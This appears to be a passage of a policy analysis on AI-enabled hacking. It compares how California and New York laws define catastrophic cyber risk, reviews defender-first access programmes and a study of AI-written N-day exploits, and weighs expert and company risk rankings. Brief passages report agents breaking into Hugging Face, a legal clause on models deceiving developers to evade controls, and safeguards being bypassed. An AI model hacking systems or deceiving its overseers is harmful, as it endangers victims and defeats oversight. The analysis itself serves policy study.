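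Hochul then reportedly threatened a veto unless legislators replaced the entire text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and Bores compromised. The amending law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copied California's definition of catastrophic risk, so the New York law gained an explicit cyber clause and no longer banned unsafe releases. The amendment kept New York's faster reporting deadline, set up an office in the Department of Financial Services to receive the reports, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

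A May 2026 bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), would make New York's law stricter again by having the new office set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks by July 2028. It was in committee in June. The bill would not change the definition of catastrophic risk, so the standards would not have to cover hacking directed by people.

### Two invented attacks

Two examples show how much depends on a few words. In the first, a man with modest hacking skills tells a frontier model to shut down a regional power grid. He gives it the tools, reads its reports and approves each main step. The blackout, during a heatwave, kills 120 people and ruins $1.5 billion of equipment and goods.

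The second hypothetical attack resembles GTG-1002, the Chinese campaign that used Claude, but is more successful. AI agents do 90 percent of the work of stealing data from 30 organisations, while their operators approve each break-in and decide what to keep. Nobody dies, but each victim loses $40 million, for a total of $1.2 billion. Ten of the victims run critical infrastructure. For now, we assume that a court would accept these sums as damage to property.

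| Text | Blackout | Espionage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 draft | Covered, if the attack would have been much harder without the model | Probably not |
| SB 1047, final | Covered | Probably covered, as an autonomous crime |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Covered | Covered |
| SB 53, as enacted | Not covered | Not covered |
| RAISE, as passed and signed | Not covered | Not covered |
| RAISE, as amended | Not covered | Not covered |

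The blackout clearly falls under SB 1047, because the model attacked critical infrastructure and the harm far exceeded the threshold. SB 53 and both versions of RAISE exclude it only because the man supervised the model. He has committed serious crimes in any case, but the clauses determine the developer's duties, and under SB 53 the developer would not have to report these 120 deaths as a critical safety incident.

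The espionage campaign does not fit SB 1047's cyber clause. The ten critical-infrastructure victims lost a total of $400 million, which is below the clause's $500 million threshold, and losses at the other twenty victims don't count because they aren't critical infrastructure. But the final bill also had a clause on crimes committed by models with "limited" human oversight, which applied regardless of the target. Operators who make a few decisions per victim arguably provide limited oversight. The enacted laws apply only if there is no meaningful oversight, which is much harder to argue when operators authorise every break-in.

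If the man instead gives the model one instruction and leaves it to run unattended, SB 53 probably covers the blackout, though the developer could argue that giving the order was itself a meaningful intervention. If the spies let their agents choose the victims, the law also requires that the damage come from "a single incident". If a court treats the espionage campaign as one incident, the damage is $1.2 billion and the law applies. If it sees 30 incidents, each did $40 million of damage, far below the law's damage threshold. The July draft avoided this problem by also counting a "scheme, or course of conduct".

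The distinction between supervised and unsupervised attacks is hard to defend as a measure of danger. Victims suffer the same harm either way, and people closely directed several of the worst break-ins that Anthropic has reported. A developer also may not know whether a user is supervising the model.

The gap between unsupervised and human-supervised attacks is smaller in practice than it appears in the table. The laws require developers to assess risks in advance, and a model that can black out a region unsupervised can also do so under human supervision. A developer that takes the risk of unsupervised attacks seriously will test for the relevant skills and add filters that hinder both kinds of attack. The gap is widest for models that can greatly help a hacker but cannot finish an attack alone.

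The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 meet the autonomy condition far more clearly than either invented case, but the known damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack under SB 53. The critical safety incidents it covers also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so lawyers could dispute whether that exception applies. SB 53 does require large developers to assess risks from models they use only internally, which Trump's June 2026 order leaves out.

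### Cause

Several people and programs may contribute to one cyberattack. For example, one model might find a vulnerability, another might write the exploit, and a person might launch it. SB 1047 covered harm that a model had "caused or materially enabled". SB 53 covers harm to which the developer's activities would "materially contribute", but excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model's own contribution was not material. Neither text specifies how large a contribution must be to count as material.

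The signed version of RAISE set stricter conditions for harm that a person inflicts. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the harm had to be reasonably preventable through better design or security, and the person's conduct had to be foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities.

"Probable" is hard to apply to a product with many users. Suppose each user has a 1 in 100 million chance of trying to black out a city. If a developer has 100 million users, the chance that at least one will try is about 63 percent, because 1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)^100,000,000 ≈ 0.63. Whether the attack is a probable consequence therefore depends on whether a court considers one customer or all of them. The 2026 amendment removed this test, which makes it easier to show that a risk counts, though developers may still argue that somebody else was responsible.

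### Economic damage

SB 53 counts "damage to, or loss of, property". An earlier draft also counted damage to "rights in money", a phrase that the signed version of RAISE kept. Suppose a blackout killed nobody but caused $1.2 billion in lost sales and wages and $300 million in ruined equipment and food. If a court decided that lost sales and wages are not property, only the $300 million would count, which is far below SB 53's threshold. SB 1047 required $500 million of "damage" without mentioning property, so the same blackout would have had a better chance of qualifying.

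Losses from espionage are even harder to price, because the victim keeps the original data. SB 53 defines property to include intangible property, which should cover trade secrets. But the cost of developing a secret, its value to a competitor and the cost of cleaning up after the theft can differ widely. A government's list of informants has no market price, although stealing it could do more harm than stealing any company's designs.

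Both states exclude falls in share value. This is sensible, because a $1 trillion company loses $1 billion in value whenever its share price falls by 0.1%. Without the exclusion, an embarrassing but harmless break-in at a large company could count as a catastrophe.

### Public information

Developers reasonably object to being held responsible for facts that anyone can look up. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. But models below the bill's size threshold were not covered, so a developer could have argued that dangerous instructions were already public because a small model gave them out. SB 53 closes this loophole by requiring that the information be available from a source other than a foundation model of any size. The public version must also be "substantially similar" in form. If a model assembles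 a working plan from facts scattered across fifty papers, its developer is therefore not exempt merely because each paper is public.

The exemption for publicly available information would have mattered more for hacking under SB 1047 than it does under SB 53. A software company's public notice may describe a vulnerability in two sentences, and a model may turn that into a working exploit. Because only the vulnerability was public, the exemption should not cover the exploit unless someone had already posted it online. Such questions seldom arise under SB 53, because its exemption covers information that a model gives people, while its cyber clause covers what a model does by itself.

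### The weapons clause

SB 53's clause on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers a model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing such a weapon, even if the person receiving the help directs every step. Suppose a model gives one person expert help to release a nerve agent and another expert help to shut down a hospital network. Each attack kills 60 people, and each attacker stays in charge throughout. Only the nerve agent case counts as a catastrophic risk.

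Under SB 1047, a weapon had to cause mass casualties to qualify, regardless of the financial damage, while a cyberattack could qualify through damage alone. The cyberattack clause applied only to attacks on critical infrastructure. Both clauses covered people who used a model as a tool.

Legislators could have written "expert-level assistance" into the cyber clause as well and kept its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, which would have covered the supervised blackout. The EU's code of practice already covers help of this kind. There is a case for being more careful with the cyber clause, because security professionals ask models for help with hacking every day, while few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to release a nerve agent. A duty that covered all help with hacking might lead developers to refuse requests from the people who fix vulnerabilities, but the thresholds already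 exclude ordinary security work.

The enacted state laws therefore treat biological weapons mainly as a misuse risk and hacking mainly as a loss-of-control risk. Legislators settled on that wording in September 2025, two months before Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002, a human-directed hacking campaign. New York adopted the same wording four months after the account was published.

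## Treating AI hacking ability as a tool of defence

Many companies and officials argued that defenders should get the best hacking models before anyone else. Anthropic acted on this idea when it restricted access to Mythos Preview, and so did Trump when his June 2026 order gave "trusted partners" early access to new models.

### Why defenders might gain more

Anthropic made the case in April 2026, when it launched Project Glasswing. The argument runs roughly as follows:

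- A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the people who maintain the software.
- Once they fix the flaw, it disappears from every copy that installs the update.
- Other developers, and eventually criminals, will get similar models, but not immediately.
- Defenders who get a strong model first can therefore remove many flaws before attackers start looking.

The best precedent for using AI hacking ability in defence is fuzzing, an older way of finding flaws by making programs crash. Attackers use fuzzers too, but developers can run them on every new version before release, and fuzzing has probably helped defenders more than attackers. AI models also find flaws that fuzzers miss. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many applications use to process video. Automated tools had run the flawed line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

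Unlike a fuzzer, Mythos Preview can write exploits as well as find bugs. When a fuzzer crashes a program, someone with rare skills must still work out whether the crash is useful and write an exploit. The shortage of such people used to protect defenders.

Defenders also have more to do than attackers once they know of a flaw. They have to write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and install it on every affected machine, including hospital equipment and factory controllers that can rarely go offline. Justin Cappos of New York University said AI was not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The gap may be small, since the systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge patched most of the planted flaws they found.

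The argument for using AI hacking ability as a tool of defence is strongest for new software, which developers can search for flaws before anyone can attack it. For software already running on millions of machines, the argument depends on how quickly people install the fixes.

### Who gets the models first

Glasswing began with eleven outside partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners can use the credits to write patches as well as find flaws, but the $4 million donation looks small compared with the backlog of reports that volunteer developers now face.

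In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its scheme for vetting security professionals, who can now apply for one of three levels of access to models that refuse fewer hacking requests. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still saw fixing flaws as the bottleneck.

OpenAI runs similar programmes. Under one, Patch the Planet, the security firm Calif audited the programming language PHP, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The foundation also used Daybreak Red, another OpenAI offering, to check reports of flaws.

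These programmes leave out many of the organisations that attackers hit. A rural hospital writes little software, so it benefits mainly when its suppliers release patches and its own staff install them. Companies that write their own software but were not chosen, such as the euro area's banks in mid-2026, had to search it for flaws with weaker tools. In choosing partners, the AI developers also give some companies a head start over their competitors. Glasswing's first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with security companies that had to wait.

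*Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. By October, the programme had verified at least 129,000, according to *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026). VulnCheck put the 442 entries crediting Anthropic at about 0.5 percent of all those added to the public vulnerability catalogue in 2026, which implies a total of roughly 90,000, fewer than the flaws Glasswing had verified. If each entry covers one flaw, tens of thousands of Glasswing's findings have no public entry.

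*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software quietly. VulnCheck's low count of fixes covers only open-source software, so it is a poor measure of the whole programme. But outsiders can't check how many of the 129,000 flaws were serious, or how many the partners have fixed.

### The American clearinghouse

Trump's June order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. Under the order, the clearinghouse was to coordinate searches so that participants do not get in one another's way, to confirm which flaws are real, and to decide which patches should come first. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle.

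The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with help from the civilian cyber agency CISA and the Pentagon. Outsiders report flaws through a platform that officials developed with Carnegie Mellon University, and the government also planned to search for flaws with commercial models such as Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

Such coordination is needed because several companies searching the same program can easily send its volunteer developers the same bug. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 of its own open-source findings as duplicates. A clearinghouse could merge and rank the reports. But a central list of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a foreign spy. The order directs the Treasury to consult the NSA, so Matthew Guariglia's warning to Congress that the government might withhold flaws to use them for spying applies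 too.

The White House announced that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking flaws, but gave no figures. Red Hat, an open-source software company owned by IBM, said its own clearinghouse, Lightwell, had remediated 400 open-source vulnerabilities by October (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*).

### From a patch to an exploit

Working out how to exploit a flaw from the patch that fixes it used to be slow, specialised work. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws, known as N-days, took attackers a month or more to exploit. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues), published by Anthropic in June 2026, tested how much faster AI models could do this work.

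The researchers gave six models 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. The models could see the source code changes but not the bug reports, and had no internet access. For each flaw, a model first had to prove it had found the right bug by writing an input that crashed the old version but not the patched one. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret file. A second test used 21 patches for the core of Windows. Microsoft doesn't publish that source code, so the models had to work from the compiled programs. To succeed, they had to start from an ordinary user's account and gain full control of the machine.

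| Result | Firefox (18 patches) | Windows (21 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes by Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Crashes by Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits by Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Its Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each.

These times somewhat understate how long an attacker would need, because they are based on the fastest of three attempts on each flaw and on the assumption that the attacker works on every flaw at once. The Firefox test also left out the rest of the browser, and the Windows exploits are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. A real attacker would still have to find targets, reach them and avoid detection.

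Even so, the results undermine ordinary patching schedules. Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of a company's devices and forces restarts on day 11. That schedule protects a company from attackers who need a month to write an exploit, but if they need only a day, some of its machines could be exposed for more than a week.

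Companies that install the most urgent patches first also risk delaying fixes for flaws that AI can exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those 14. It took full control through one rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

The study shows a problem with giving defenders access first. Every flaw that a Glasswing partner publicly fixes becomes an N-day for everyone who has not installed the fix. Attackers do not need the restricted model to exploit these flaws, since Opus 4.8, which was generally available, wrote two of the Firefox exploits with its safeguards off. Finding flaws first therefore helps defenders much less if people are slow to install the fixes.

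Automatic updates help, but they don't protect every system. On July 17, 2026, WordPress, a widely used system for building websites, fixed a serious flaw found by a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber. Many sites updated automatically right away, but millions remained vulnerable. Xiao and colleagues considered preventing flaws a more lasting remedy, for example by rewriting critical programs in languages that rule out common memory errors.

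### The PHP emergency

Defenders faced this race over PHP, which runs about 70 percent of websites. On October 21, its developers released fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

PHP's developers had noticed signs of one flaw in 2024. They knew of no way to exploit it, and every possible fix risked breaking other software or creating new problems. The small security team, which decided by consensus, kept putting off the choice. The PHP Foundation, which funds some of the developers, called the delay "a structural failure". On August 11, 2026, Calif reported a way to take over servers through the flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem. Fixing it became the foundation's top priority. This is good evidence for the defensive argument, because the most dangerous part of the skill, showing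 how to exploit a flaw, led to the fix.

The fix still took 71 days. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the developers privately prepared large web-hosting companies during that time, and that the flaws stayed mostly secret. But someone outside that group knew by October 17, when Amazon recorded the first attempted attack, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Whittaker thought the attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. The dates are consistent with that claim, but nobody knows how long the attackers had been working.

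The feared wave of break-ins did not happen at first. By October 26, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts, and a researcher had captured 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had set up to be easy to exploit. But there were no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Whittaker credited the private warnings and the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit.

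People also still had to do much of the work during the emergency. Many operators spent the first day finding out whether they ran PHP at all and whether the fix had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Since July, PHP's security team had worked through more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports and published 15 real vulnerabilities. In November, it had to fix seven more critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete PHP2Shell patch (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

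### Can organisations patch too fast?

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, a series of failures hit large American organisations. Microsoft's email and office services went down, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, and JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and Marriott had problems. An internal NSA network for classified communications also went offline. The government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures.

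Some people suspected that the rush to fix flaws found by AI was partly to blame. The evidence is thin except in the NSA's case. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems there had failed to restart after PHP patching, though the NSA itself mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". Microsoft traced its failure partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update, and neither mentioned urgent security work.

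The outages are still a useful warning about what faster patching could do. Brett Goldstein, a former chief information officer of Chicago, used to delay patches so that other organisations would find any faults first. He argued that companies can no longer wait, and noted that Microsoft had fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in one month (Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*). Early access to a model eases this dilemma only if defenders also use the time to test their patches.

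### Why biology is different

A developer can correct a program and copy the correction to millions of machines at almost no cost, but nobody can update people's immune systems that way. A model that predicts how a virus might change to escape immunity could help vaccine makers prepare for new variants, so this dangerous ability has some defensive use. But although Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, it needed until December to test the vaccine and obtain US authorisation. The 30-day preview in Trump's June order could let a bank fix many programs, but would be far too short for a vaccine trial.

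DNA screening is closer to software, because an update to it could spread as quickly as any other patch. A model that can recognise a disguised dangerous sequence could help suppliers refuse orders for it. In 2025, Microsoft researchers found that versions of known toxins redesigned with AI could get past suppliers' screening software, and they worked with the software's makers on an update that caught most of them. The update cannot stop an order placed with a supplier that doesn't screen.

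## Expert rankings and company thresholds for cyber and biological risk

Whether hacking or biological weapons should rank first depends on what the ranking measures. The phrase "nearest-term catastrophic risk" combines three measures:

- nearness, or how long people should expect to wait for the event;
- probability, or the chance that it happens at least once in a stated period;
- severity, or how much harm it does if it happens.

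The word "catastrophic" also sets a minimum severity, and people disagree about where to set it.

Ranking risks by how soon they might occur usually gives the same order as ranking them by probability, but not always. For example, if nobody can build a certain weapon before 2035 but several groups probably will soon afterwards, an attack with it is distant but likely over the next 20 years.

### An invented comparison

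Suppose a country faces two dangers, a large cyberattack and an engineered pandemic. The expected yearly harm from each is the chance of it happening in one year multiplied by the harm it would do. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Cyberattack | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 20% | 0.05% |
| Average wait | 5 years | 2,000 years |
| Chance within five years | 67% | 0.25% |
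| Deaths if it happens | 100 | 20 million |
| Damage if it happens | $50 billion | $10 trillion |
| Expected deaths per year | 20 | 10,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 billion | $5 billion |

In the table, the cyberattack ranks as the soonest and most likely danger, with the highest expected damage, while the pandemic ranks as the most severe, with the most expected deaths. A finance minister and a health minister could therefore reasonably disagree about which to address first.

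The pandemic would still rank above the cyberattack in expected deaths unless its yearly chance were below one in a million, 500 times lower than in the table.

AI policy should count only the part of each risk that AI adds, which can reverse the ranking. If AI accounts for half of the yearly chance of the cyberattack and none of the pandemic's, it adds ten expected deaths a year, all from the cyberattack. If AI accounts for one thousandth of the pandemic's chance, it adds ten expected deaths a year from the pandemic too. The ranking of biological risk therefore depends heavily on how much AI helps an attacker, which laboratory trials have only begun to measure.

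### A survey of 272 experts

The largest recent attempt to rank AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

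The experts rated the severity of only those risks they knew something about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. This method separates likelihood from severity better than a single score would, because an expert who expects moderate harm can still assign 20 points to the catastrophic level.

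The experts gave "weapons & cyberattacks" an average 21 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual (95 percent confidence interval 15.1 to 27.5). With practical, cost-effective precautions, the figure fell to 12 percent. They rated the category's severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average, the same as for competition between AI developers, which they gave a 16.6 percent chance of catastrophe. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 26.8 percent included weapons and cyberattacks, more than included any other risk.

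These figures cannot show whether experts ranked hacking above biological weapons, because the category includes malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another high-ranking category, "dangerous capabilities", also includes both weapons development and hacking.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that their thresholds for different kinds of catastrophic harm, including a million deaths and $100 billion in financial losses, might not be equivalent. US regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths equivalent to over $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A cyberattack could therefore count as a catastrophe while doing much less harm than a pandemic that only just qualified. The scale also has a gap between "severe" losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones,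 which begin at $100 billion. The hypothetical $50 billion cyberattack falls into that gap, although it would easily pass the $1 billion threshold in California's law.

The probabilities may also be too high. People who agree to take a survey about AI risks may worry about them more than their colleagues do, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Saeri and colleagues compared their results with those of forecasting tournaments, where forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent. The tournaments used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, around 800 million deaths in one case, so the gap does not prove that the experts' estimates are too high. The forecasters assessed AI as a single risk, so their estimates do not show whether hacking or biology is the greater risk. The survey ended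 about five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the experts might answer differently now.

### Two reports by groups of scientists

The second *International AI Safety Report*, from early 2026, discussed cyber and biological risks separately and did not rank them, though only its evidence on hacking included real attacks.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, followed in July. It said that misuse incidents had grown "precipitously", and named cyberattacks and sexual abuse material as the main examples. It also said that new models had increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent, similar to the jump Mozilla reported for Firefox. On biology and chemistry, it reported that models had overtaken PhD-level experts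 on some benchmarks, and that people could consistently bypass these models' safeguards.

The contributors also set different goals for the two risks. For hacking, they wanted testing and defence to "move ahead of offence", with faster patching and shared reports of serious incidents. For biology, they wanted to prevent models from meaningfully advancing weapons development, and to keep dangerous abilities away from novices by filtering training data and screening DNA orders. These goals are consistent with seeing hacking as a contest already under way and biological attack as something to prevent. That view supports ranking hacking as the more immediate risk, but it gives little basis for judging which danger is worse.

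### What companies count as dangerous

AI developers have to decide when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, compares its six members' rules as they stood in January 2026. The table simplifies the cyber thresholds in that paper.

| Company | What a model must be able to do |
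|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected company network automatically, exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them, or enable fraud that does widespread economic damage |
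| Microsoft ("high") | Give people with low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI ("High") | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |

The companies' rules mostly address help for people with little expertise and attacks that need no human. They seldom deal with skilled government hackers, although the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that these hackers might be able to do the most harm. The Forum also noted that the companies had not agreed on what counts as "significant" help.

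Biological thresholds focus more on who gets help and on mass death. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two. The first covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. The second covers models that could replace one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

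None of the cyber thresholds in the table requires deaths. A model that crosses a company's cyber threshold may therefore be less dangerous than one that crosses its biological threshold, even if the company gives both the same label, such as "High".

### When companies added stronger safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI acted on biological risk before cyber risk. Anthropic applied its stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI warned in June that its models were approaching its "High" level for biology, and in July it gave ChatGPT Agent that rating, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

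OpenAI's models improved quickly at hacking in 2025. GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a set of capture-the-flag tasks in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. In December the company announced that it would plan as though every new model might reach "High" for cyber as well. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman announced the first model to reach that level on February 5, 2026. ChatGPT Agent had received its biological rating about seven months earlier.

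In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, its highest for cyber risk, for its forthcoming model Astra. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI acted before it was certain that the model had reached the threshold.

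Under OpenAI's rules, a "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development. The company stopped work on Astra wherever security controls were too weak. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that it also paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covered. The attack on Hugging Face was another reason for these measures, so they do not show what a "Critical" rating alone would have led to.

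OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber. OpenAI still released it to the public on September 3, with stronger protections.

### Did any company drop the cyber category?

Anthropic removed hacking from its main safety policy on February 24, 2026, eleven days after the Frontier Model Forum reported that every member's policy listed advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Hacking had never been a full category with its own required safeguards, and the older policy had listed it only as an ability under "active assessment". The new policy also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, found no explanation for either removal and suggested that the company might now consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

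Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. The July version of the policy still had no cyber threshold.

One possible explanation is that Anthropic had changed its definition of a catastrophe. In 2023 the term meant roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By July 2026 the company's policy used it for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A wave of attacks that cost $300 billion would have met the first definition but might not meet the second. Anthropic could therefore believe both that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release and that hacking did not belong in a policy on catastrophes.

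The removal still narrows Anthropic's commitments. The company promises to assess at least the threats listed in the policy in its regular risk reports, and hacking is no longer on the list. Outsiders can see that the company restricted Mythos Preview, but the policy has no cyber threshold they can use to judge its next decision. Anthropic handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk, such as California's, in separate documents.

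Google DeepMind kept its cyber category but made it vaguer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared two versions of the company's framework and found that the company had merged two cyber thresholds, which included numerical benchmarks, into one general definition. The company also made its wording on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons less precise, so the change is not evidence that it had become less concerned about hacking in particular.

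### The case that cyberattacks are rarely catastrophic

The history of hacking supports the view that Williams and Freund attributed to Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum gives the Morris worm and NotPetya as its examples of catastrophic cyberattacks. The Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, hit about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers on the internet in 1988, and operators cleaned up most of the infected machines within days. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, wiped computers at companies around the world. A former White House official put the damage at more than $10 billion, which is only about a tenth of what Saeri and colleagues required for a catastrophe.

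Few people are known to have died because of cyberattacks, far fewer than a million. In 2024, an attack on a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals delayed a patient's results, and the hospital later found that the delay had contributed to the patient's death. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers and led British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments, but Ghafur and colleagues (2019) studied hospital records and found no increase in deaths. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and technicians restored it within hours by operating switches by hand.

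Several factors help explain this record. People can restore data from backups and run many services by hand for a while. Criminals want victims who can still pay a ransom, and governments that could do more damage have to fear retaliation. Power stations and water plants also use different equipment, so an attack that works on one may fail on the next. By contrast, a virus that infects people can keep spreading without its maker's help, and the deaths it causes can't be reversed.

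### Attacks on many systems at once

The main reply is that recovery has depended on most other systems still working. If a region has ten equally busy emergency departments and hackers close one, each of the other nine has to take about 11 percent more patients, which staff can probably manage. If hackers close eight, the remaining two each have to take five times their normal number, and patients will die waiting. Closing eight times as many departments could therefore do far more than eight times as much harm. Similarly, the technicians who restored Ukraine's power could not have been at hundreds of damaged substations on the same night.

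AI could make such attacks easier by removing the shortage of skilled people that used to limit them. The Frontier Model Forum warned that autonomous systems could attack many targets at once and without rest, which might overwhelm human defenders. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents but only one target. Agents could also adapt an attack to each power company's equipment, which once took specialists months. Using different systems would then give power companies less protection.

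Many systems have already failed together without a catastrophe, which is the strongest evidence against this reply. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including those at airlines, banks and hospitals, and most organisations recovered within days. But that was an accident with a known cause and a simple repair, whereas an attacker could destroy data and backups, hide the cause, and strike again during the recovery.

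Past cyberattacks are good evidence that an attack on one company or one city's power supply will not kill a million people, but they are much weaker evidence about thousands of AI agents attacking hospitals, power and water together, because nobody has tried that. The most plausible route to mass death is a blackout lasting weeks over a large area, which would also stop water pumps, fuel deliveries and hospital equipment. To cause one, attackers would have to damage equipment that takes months to replace, or keep control of the network while others tried to regain it. AI agents have successfully attacked a simulated industrial control system, but no known test or incident has shown them keeping a real power grid down for weeks.
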